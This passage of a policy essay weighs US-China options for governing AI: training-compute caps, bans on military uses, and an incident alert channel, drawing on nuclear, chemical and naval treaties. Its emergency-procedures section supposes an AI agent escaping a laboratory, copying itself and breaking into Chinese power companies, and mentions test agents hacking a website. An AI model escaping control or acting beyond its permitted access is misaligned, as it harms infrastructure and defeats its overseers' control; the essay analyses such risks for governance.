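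The caps also differ in what they count. Scher and colleagues count the operations that adjust a model's parameters. Aguirre counts those too, along with preparing the data, running the finished model, and the computing used to generate any AI-written text in the training data, traced back until a human has made a significant change. A developer that relied heavily on AI-written text would reach Aguirre's 10²⁷ cap much sooner, so it is stricter than it looks.

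A high cap may not stay high for long. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- or fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, developers would close a thousandfold gap in four to five years, and a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the cap would reach it in about 18 months. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP was well above every model when Aguirre chose it, but it may already restrict the largest developers, or soon will.

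### Numbers already in law

Several governments have already put FLOP thresholds into law, though only to identify models that may need closer scrutiny. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this second threshold, then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

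Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. MIRI's concern about better algorithms is instead a reason to lower the threshold over time. A higher threshold suits officials with limited staff, but a treaty meant to prevent loss of control needs one below the amount of compute at which models become dangerous.

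Under another EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 130 times the amount at which the MIRI draft would ban post-training.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same figure. Two federal measures also used it. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above the threshold, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The export rules that Biden's officials issued in their last days in office used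 the same threshold for "controlled models", and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw them.

China appears to have no compute threshold in binding law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model. A treaty with a FLOP limit would probably give China its first such threshold, although any Chinese company that offers a large model in the EU already has to count the compute used to train it.

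### Would both sides get the same total?

Erben and colleagues warn that there is no standard method of counting training compute for every kind of model and training. The main difficulty is deciding what to include. They leave out failed experiments and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, although the AI Act's preamble lists generating such data among the activities that count. If a developer combines ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into one, the total could be counted as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest model, but acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute.

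The length of the numbers also matters. Chips work about twice as fast when they handle numbers with half as many digits, and some experimental designs use much shorter numbers still. In a design that stores each parameter in a single bit, the factor of 6 in the rule of thumb might fall to 0.16. Scher and colleagues try to close this loophole by counting either raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

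A treaty can settle such questions by choosing a rule, which doesn't have to be the best one as long as both sides use it. But Erben and colleagues expect every definition to encourage designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose, so someone has to keep revising the definition. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

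The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 shows how long agreement on measurement can take. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was clear, but each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant earth tremors. The hard rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the shock better than the ground in Nevada, so American formulas based on Nevada overstated the size of Soviet tests. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations, but in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. That year each side measured an explosion at the other's test site with its own instruments. The two governments agreed on a measurement protocol in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev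 signed it.

Both governments had said they would respect the limit in the meantime, so an agreed number can influence behaviour before the parties agree how to measure it. They also had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, and a FLOP limit could use a similar allowance. But a 16-year wait would be far too long for AI, so Washington and Beijing would do better to compare their measurement methods before signing.

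The two governments could start by practising their compute calculations on a model whose details are already public. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million hours of chip time for the main training of DeepSeek-V3, much of it in an 8-bit format. At 40 percent utilisation, an inspector who used the chips' 16-bit peak speed would get 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ from the rule of thumb. One who used the 8-bit peak would get 7.6 × 10²⁴. A disagreement of that size could decide whether a model near the cap is legal, so it would be better to discover it in an exercise, before either government accuses the other of a violation.

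### What tonnage could do

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited a quantity that was easier to check than training compute. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed that no new battleship would exceed 35,000 tons, and they capped the total tonnage of each fleet. A foreign officer could estimate a finished ship's weight from the length and breadth of its hull and how deep it sat in the water. A finished AI model contains no record of how many operations went into it, so somebody has to watch the training or keep the logs. Afterwards, outsiders can at best look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest.

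But navies measured tonnage in different ways, so the treaty had to invent a common measure. It defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. The H100-equivalent is a similarly artificial unit. It is also the closest thing AI has to tonnage, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. A limit on clusters is therefore easier to compare with the naval treaty than a limit on training runs.

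Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, since its parties had to scrap dozens of large warships. They claim only that precedents show such measures are feasible, not that the measures will work. The comparison is incomplete, because the MIRI draft would not require countries to scrap anything. Countries would keep using models stronger than any they could lawfully train, as if the naval powers had kept their biggest battleships and agreed to build only small ones.

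The treaty largely stopped the building of battleships for more than a decade. It was less successful with cruisers, a smaller class of warship. It limited the size of each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number a country could build, and the navies began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. Designers saved weight wherever they could to fit in more guns and armour. Italy and Japan built some cruisers that were well over the limit and declared them as 10,000 tons, and there were no treaty inspectors to check. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

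A cap on each model's training compute would similarly encourage developers to train many models just below it and compete to get more ability out of every permitted operation. Scher and colleagues expect this, so their draft also restricts research into better training methods. Such a restriction is far more intrusive than a compute cap and much harder to define. Aguirre instead relies on caps and licences, and accepts that better algorithms may mean his cap has to be lowered or becomes largely irrelevant.

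## The case for banning particular uses

Banning a particular use avoids the problem of measuring AI systems. Washington and Beijing could agree that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon. They would not first have to settle how to count operations in an 8-bit format or how to test whether a model can do research alone. The ban would cover a simple program from the 1980s as well as the strongest model of 2030, and better algorithms would not make the rule outdated.

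Such a ban would not slow down any company either. A laboratory could train the largest model it could afford and sell it to banks and hospitals, so neither government would have to fight its own industry. Bessent relied on this point in November 2026 when he said a new understanding with China on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", Lawder and Chiacu report. In the same interview he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had moved that Monday to restrict China's access to advanced chips further. A ban on one military use was apparently not hard to negotiate that week, though a joint cap on training would have been.

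Banning particular uses also seems to burden the two countries more equally than capping compute. A compute cap restricts the leader in AI most, while a ban on automated nuclear launch requires the leader to give up no more than the follower. This is only true of uses that neither side values much. If a use is valuable, the country with the better models gives up more by agreeing to ban it.

Supporters can also point out that American and Chinese presidents have accepted a ban on one use of AI and, if Bessent's account is right, on a second. The presidents have discussed AI for several years without accepting a compute threshold or a capability trigger.

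### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account of the meeting contained the same commitment, so both governments have publicly confirmed it.

The agreement on AI and nuclear weapons is narrower than most summaries suggest. Camp and Bachman describe it as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, but its wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI could still watch for incoming missiles, assess whether a warning was real, rank targets and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might have little information besides that recommendation.

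The commitment required no change in US policy, since the Pentagon had already adopted the same policy in its 2022 review of nuclear forces. It created no legal duty and no inspections. Some people also regard nuclear use as a unique case that implies little about other uses of AI. Camp and Bachman were more hopeful, and proposed building on the commitment with official talks about military AI in general.

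### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The understanding of November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Bessent announced it on CNBC the day after the leaders met, and he worded it in three ways, using "SI" for superintelligence:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
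- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These wordings set different rules. Suppose a general orders an offensive and sends in drones that choose their own targets. The first wording forbids this unless a person takes part in each choice. The third permits it, because a person launched the operation. Under the second, it depends on whether one drone strike is a "major military action", a term nobody has defined. Neither government has defined "autonomous" or "involved" either, or explained which systems count as SI.

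The Chinese accounts neither confirm nor deny Bessent's version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is Xi's statement, not a joint one, and it doesn't mention the armed forces. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report repeats it and says Trump proposed cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. The only joint result it lists is a decision to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". Both reports appeared the day before Bessent spoke, and Xi's statement is compatible with Bessent's version. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that the two sides had yet to explain how the understanding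 would work.

In a written declaration that day, the leaders and Vladimir Putin said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On military AI, the only public record is one American official's description of a conversation.

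### Why inspectors can't see a use

Chinese inspectors who wanted to check that a person approves every major American use of force would learn little from the chips or the model. As Hickey (2024) explains in *The GPT Dilemma*, a general-purpose model can easily switch tasks. A model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence, one that helps doctors with diagnoses can help medics decide whom to treat first on a battlefield, and one that plans supermarket deliveries can do much the same for an army.

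Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, borrows two ideas from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe: distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and integration, or how deeply the technology is built into both civilian and military sectors. If distinguishability is low, inspectors have to see a lot before they can be sure of anything, and if integration is also high, what they see may expose a military weakness. General-purpose AI has both problems, which makes it about the hardest kind of technology to monitor. For example, an inspector who saw enough of a missile command system to confirm that it needs a human's approval would probably also learn how to disrupt it.

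Drones are one exception. They have little room for chips and can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so Hickey expects their software to differ from an office assistant's. But in research and military planning, the same models could serve civilians and soldiers almost unchanged.

A successful inspection would not stay valid for long either, because a technician could remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors left. A person can also approve decisions without really considering them. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation can approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift, and the records would show a human decision for each one.

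### Why some bans hold anyway

A government has a reason to cheat when

G > p × L

where G is what the forbidden use is worth to it, p is the chance that the other side finds out, and L is what it would then lose. Inspections work by raising p. If inspections are impossible and p is close to zero, a ban can still hold, but only if G is close to zero too, or negative.

For automated nuclear launch, G is probably negative. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up personal authority over the country's survival and risks a war started by a technical fault. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Each government has its own reason to keep a person in Petrov's role, whether or not it can monitor the other.

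Governments can still be tempted to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Once activated in a crisis, the system would check for nuclear explosions and for lost contact with the high command. If it found both, the authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a bunker. Soviet designers considered leaving out the crew but decided against it. If new weapons cut the warning time to a minute or two, the Lima commitment would be harder to keep, and a future government might choose to leave the crew out.

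### Germs, chemicals and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how hard it is to verify a ban that depends on purpose. It forbids states to make or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The ban covers possession as well as use, but legality depends on purpose, and a laboratory growing anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one growing it for a bomb. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

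For the United States, G was low. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, after his advisers concluded that they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders disagreed, and after signing the convention they expanded their programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty did little to expose the cheating. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 helped expose the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force.

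The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines its subject by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes. This wording covers even poisons that were unknown when diplomats wrote it. In 2018, according to the British government, Russian agents tried to kill a former spy in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. The convention's lists of controlled chemicals did not include any Novichok until 2020, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. A ban on particular uses of AI would likewise cover new models before anyone could add them to a list of dangerous ones.

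But the chemical convention's words "types and quantities" give inspectors something to check besides stated intentions. Factories use phosgene, a First World War poison, to make plastics, so inspectors can compare what a plant holds with what it sells. For the most dangerous chemicals, a state may keep no more than one tonne in total. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes. That total did not include undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in March 2017.

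The quantity of a chemical can help inspectors judge its purpose, but AI has no good equivalent. A data centre running a general-purpose model doesn't call for an explanation the way ten tonnes of a nerve-gas ingredient would, and an extra copy of the model costs almost nothing. A purpose-based ban on AI would be as broad as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its checks would be roughly as weak as those of the Biological Weapons Convention.

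The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever their purpose. Similar missiles remained legal on ships and aircraft. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. In Hickey's view, the treaty was possible because both governments considered these weapons destabilising and each was confident it could recognise the other's.

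Banned missiles could still be hard to recognise, because part of the SS-20 closely resembled part of the SS-25, a longer-range missile the Soviet Union could keep. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for years and could scan large containers as they left. The treaty eventually failed over a similar overlap between legal and banned weapons. It allowed tests of air- and sea-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. American officials said that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile through tests that each looked legal, first firing it to long range from a fixed launcher and then to short range from a mobile one. The United States withdrew in 2019.

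Hickey considers limits on weapons platforms more workable than limits on general-purpose models. A ban on uncrewed aircraft that carry nuclear weapons would be one such limit. Inspectors can check for a cockpit, though they can't easily check what the software does in flight. But platform limits would miss much of what governments fear from AI, such as hacking or bad advice in a crisis, because it involves no special hardware.

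### How far a weapons ban could go

Governments have argued for 13 years about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. It gave experts two years to write a text but did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed spending five years on a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

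China has been more open to a ban, though its support has been mostly nominal. In 2018 it told the UN talks that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It defined them so narrowly that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. Few commanders want a weapon they can't switch off, so G is again close to zero and the ban would have almost no effect.

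Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). This is consistent with at least the third wording of Bessent's statement, since people can launch an operation and leave the drones to carry it out. The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons that Hickey cites requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment".

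Still, a military reorganising around such weapons is unlikely to accept a human decision for every strike. Electronic jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that can finish its mission alone has an obvious advantage. That makes G large, for China as much as for the United States. On this evidence, both governments could probably accept a rule that people must decide to start a war or a major operation, but a rule about each use of force looks unachievable for now.

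### Promising not to destroy a rival

Governments would find it hardest to give up the use of AI that could gain them the most power. If one country developed far stronger AI than any other, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. A rival might fear for its survival and attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are not sure such an advantage is possible, but think that the fear of it could be dangerous anyway. They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use AI to threaten another country's survival.

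Two things make the promise hard to believe. The country making it would be much stronger by the time it had to keep it, so its behaviour today is a poor guide. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and because power changes people. Governments usually make promises credible by attaching costs to them, and Patell and Guest go through four ways of doing so:

| Kind of cost | When the country pays | Why a rival might still doubt it |
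|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks the promise | A dominant country may no longer need its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | An aggressive government would pay too, to avoid being attacked |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | The same |
| Reducible costs, such as assets held by a third party | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | The assets may be worth far less than dominance |

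The second row is the least obvious. A sacrifice is evidence of peaceful intent only if a peaceful government is more willing to make it than an aggressive one. Here the aggressive government is at least as willing, because it gains even more by avoiding war until it is strong enough to win.

A more ambitious option, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make the forbidden act impossible. American companies might build models that lack the dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. A model might also help to invent an ordinary weapon that works without AI, or help to build a successor without these limits. And China would have to be confident that the United States had no secret models, which might require China to track large amounts of American computing power. The use prohibition would then need much the same inspections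 as a compute threshold.

Patell and Guest are more optimistic about reassuring a rival that is merely worried. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40 percent chance that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk of destruction is then 10 percent. Lowering the last figure to 20 percent would halve that risk, perhaps enough to make a preventive war seem not worth the danger. The reassurance also needs to last only until the balance of power changes again.

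For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, including sustained diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Because a company can quickly rewrite such a document, they would add institutional rules to make that harder. These measures might reassure a rival that is unsure of American intentions, but they would do little to reassure one that has already decided the United States means it harm, which is the case where a treaty is most needed.

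### What about models nobody can control?

A laboratory could comply with everything agreed in Lima and Shenzhen and still train a system that it can't control. A use prohibition restricts what people decide to do with AI, but an uncontrolled system acts in ways that nobody decided on, and its developers may have broken no rule before they lost control.

Defenders of bans on particular uses can answer that a system with no authority over weapons can do less harm when it goes wrong. This is a good reason to keep AI out of nuclear command even if every other part of an agreement fails. But the answer is only partial, because a system that could escape from a laboratory might also be able to break into military networks or cause a catastrophe without weapons.

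The governments could also ban a use inside the laboratory, such as letting AI design and train its successor without human approval. That would address loss of control directly, but this kind of ban is the least likely to hold. Companies already rely on models for much of their research, so G is large and growing. Outsiders would have only the company's records to rely on, so p is small. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew under the same two conditions.

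A more political defence is that easy agreements lead to harder ones, but the evidence so far is thin. The official talks lapsed within months of the Lima meeting, and when the two governments returned to the subject of human control two years later, they produced a broader idea with a weaker record. Hickey suggests going further and agreeing red lines against developing models with certain high-risk abilities, such as copying themselves. Such a rule would restrict development, but officials could enforce it only by testing what each model can do, which would make it a capability trigger.

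## The case for emergency procedures

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory during a test and starts breaking into Chinese power companies. Officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers and have no quick way to tell whether it was deliberate. Both governments would want Beijing to know that it was an accident. An emergency procedure gives one government a way to explain what happened and the other some reason to believe the explanation.

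Emergency procedures can help two governments that don't trust each other, because neither gains from a war that starts by mistake, and both stay free to build whatever they like. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the new incident channel would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that it has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control.

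Both leaders probably accepted the alert system because it sets no limits. Trump agreed to it in September 2026 while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. A president with that view can accept a line for warnings even if he would refuse a compute threshold.

Supporters also expect regular contact to make harder agreements possible. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to develop a "habit of talking" before they need one. An official channel also gives Chinese officials permission to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, stressed that they need a "green light from the top" before they can discuss such things at all, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper China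 Daily.

### The incident channel so far

On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. They proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent described a communication channel rather than a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on chips, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the topics but contained no response to the proposal.

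Within a week, both governments announced the channel in nearly matching statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes. Neither statement includes the American condition about national security, so read literally, both would cover a chatbot that gave someone bad medical advice, which can't be what either side meant.

Both texts also record only an agreement "to establish" the channel. The headline of Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) suggests that on 3 October, a week after the announcement, the US had yet to make its proposal, so the leaders had perhaps agreed on little more than the idea. In November Bessent spoke of a direct channel for "serious incidents". He wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds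 Remain Unclear* (2026). The article adds that public statements don't reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. China's account of the Shenzhen summit two days later promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open.

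The channel is hard to staff because it grew out of trade talks. Officials who negotiate tariffs know each other well, but they don't run an overnight emergency desk. The two armed forces are also due to sign their own memorandum on crisis communications, so officers on both sides would have to know which line to use if an AI-controlled military drone strayed across a border.

### From first suspicion to final review

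A working procedure starts with a definition of an incident, such as "an event in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control, or attacks essential services on anyone's orders, and which could seriously harm the other country or look to it like an attack". Including events that could look like an attack matters most for preventing a war, and it covers events that do no damage. But the definition would probably leave out the episode in which OpenAI's agents hacked into the website Hugging Face during testing, unless the agents had gone on to hack Chinese systems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested a similar boundary at the Brookings event when he said he hoped for a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross or might cross borders.

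A 24-hour reporting deadline could be too long if the escaped agent copies itself. If the number of copies doubles every two hours, one agent becomes four after four hours and 4,096 after a day. A better rule would require a brief alert within an hour or two of the first credible suspicion and a fuller account later. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already works in stages, though more slowly. Companies send an early warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

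A government also can't warn another government about an incident its own companies haven't reported to it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the reports go to the state, not the White House. China's 2025 cybersecurity rules give most network operators four hours to report a major incident. The US would need a faster domestic reporting rule before it could promise China a prompt warning.

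The alert then has to reach a named person who is awake and has the authority to act on it. The US State Department has run a round-the-clock centre since 1988 to exchange arms-control notices with Moscow, and in 2013 the two governments agreed to use it for cyber incidents as well. An AI line could work the same way, with an engineer on call at each end, since a diplomat is unlikely to know which internet addresses to block.

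Officials in Beijing also have to be sure that the message is genuine, because a criminal or the escaped agent could forge one. The safest method is for each government to hand the other a set of secret keys in person and use each key only once. This kind of encryption doesn't depend on the mathematical problems that protect most internet traffic, so it would stay secure even if someone found a weakness in them.

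Both sides should agree on their first actions in advance. The Americans would disconnect the laboratory, revoke the agent's passwords, cancel its rented computers, and preserve the logs instead of wiping everything. The Chinese would isolate the affected companies and might agree not to retaliate for, say, 12 hours, as long as the Americans kept reporting their progress. None of this requires either government to let foreign officials into a laboratory.

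Finally, engineers from both countries would meet within a month or so to compare records, establish what failed and revise the procedure. This review is the recipient's best chance to find out whether an honest-sounding warning was true, so the governments should hold it even if they are tempted to skip it once the danger has passed.

### Why some lines worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963. It used teletypes, machines that printed text, and writing gave each leader time to translate a message and think about the reply. Berkowitz notes that people have compared the AI channel to this line, known as the "red telephone".

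American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, Lyndon Johnson told Alexei Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. The agreement did not oblige either leader to send messages. The hotline worked because both governments staffed it 24 hours a day and tested it every hour, often with passages of literature, so the operators would have noticed a fault before a crisis.

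The accidents agreement of September 1971 added a duty for each government to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. Both governments also had to report unidentified objects on their warning systems if these could create the same risk.

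That condition left a lot to each government's discretion. The Soviet government kept quiet about the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. But when an explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan within about a day that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had seen the false alarm, but the submarine was on the surface in waters that the US Navy watched closely, so Gorbachev could hardly have hidden the accident.

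The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with more ordinary dangers. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of ships in formation, to signal before manoeuvring, and not to aim guns or missiles at passing vessels. Each navy also had to give three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Dangerous encounters became less common. During another Middle East war in October 1973, the two navies had roughly 150 ships in the Mediterranean and avoided a serious clash.

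Naval officers ran the agreement and met every year to review complaints, usually with little publicity. They were protecting their own crews, so each side had a reason to comply that did not depend on relations between Washington and Moscow. The negotiators had also left out issues they couldn't settle, including submerged submarines and a fixed minimum distance between ships.

American experience with China has been worse. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. A direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but American officials phoned their Chinese counterparts for hours without an answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's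 defence minister. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

| Arrangement | When a party had to use it | Routine contact |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Never | Hourly tests |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | After nuclear incidents that could lead to war | Notice of some missile launches |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Before dangerous exercises and after collisions | Yearly meetings of officers |
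| US–China leaders' line, 1998 | Never | Little |
| US–China defence line, 2008 | Never | Occasional calls by arrangement |

The successful arrangements had routine contact and people at each end whose job was to respond. A legal duty doesn't explain their success, since the hotline worked without one. In China, few officials will speak to Washington in a crisis before the leadership has decided on a position, and Beijing has often suspended military talks to show displeasure. Chinese strategists also worry that a reliable line would make American forces bolder near China's coast.

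Both failures happened when Washington wanted a conversation. A warning about an AI incident can be sent in writing, and an officer in Beijing can read it without agreeing to talk. The incident channel should therefore start as a text link with daily test messages, with telephone calls between ministers as an extra.

### The code-breaking discovery of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will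 move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

Whether this is an incident depends on the definition. It probably qualifies under the original American proposal, because the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had already publicly called on 2 December for an immediate move to the new standards. It doesn't qualify under a definition based on loss of control. The models did what their testers asked, nobody attacked anything, and the weaknesses had always existed. Bessent's phrase about serious incidents involving a country's own models could be read either way.

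If it did count, Washington would have to warn Beijing, since American companies trained the models. The companies have already told their own government, but nothing public indicates whether Washington then told Beijing. *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, relayed the companies' statement to Chinese readers the next day.

Secrecy would keep most of the useful details out of a warning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or revealed whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely. Naming a standard would show Chinese mathematicians where to look, and the NSA might lose a way of reading foreign messages. China's national encryption standard, SM2, is based on elliptic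 curves, and may share the weakness if it lies in that branch of mathematics. In that case, China would benefit most from a full warning, but sending it would also do the most damage to American intelligence.

A deadline would be just as hard to apply. The companies are withholding the exact dates and methods of their discoveries, so Beijing couldn't tell whether a warning had arrived within 24 hours or after three months. Negotiators would also have to decide whether the deadline runs from when a model produces an attack, when researchers confirm it, or when the government confirms it.

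The remaining option is for the United States to send China a short private notice, perhaps a day before the NSA's announcement, telling it that a public warning was coming, that the flaws posed no immediate threat and that China should also hurry to replace older encryption. The notice would contain almost nothing secret. Johnson describes a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. If relations had been tenser, Chinese officials might have suspected that the United States could already read their military communications. A notice wouldn't disprove that, and some officials would think it was a trick, but they would at least have an official statement to weigh against the rumours.

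### Does a warning come too late, or cost too much?

An emergency procedure takes effect late, so it offers very little protection against a system too capable for anyone to stop. People who consider such a system the main danger think no incident channel can replace a limit on development. The procedure is more useful for accidents that people can still contain, and for keeping the injured country from retaliating for an attack that nobody ordered.

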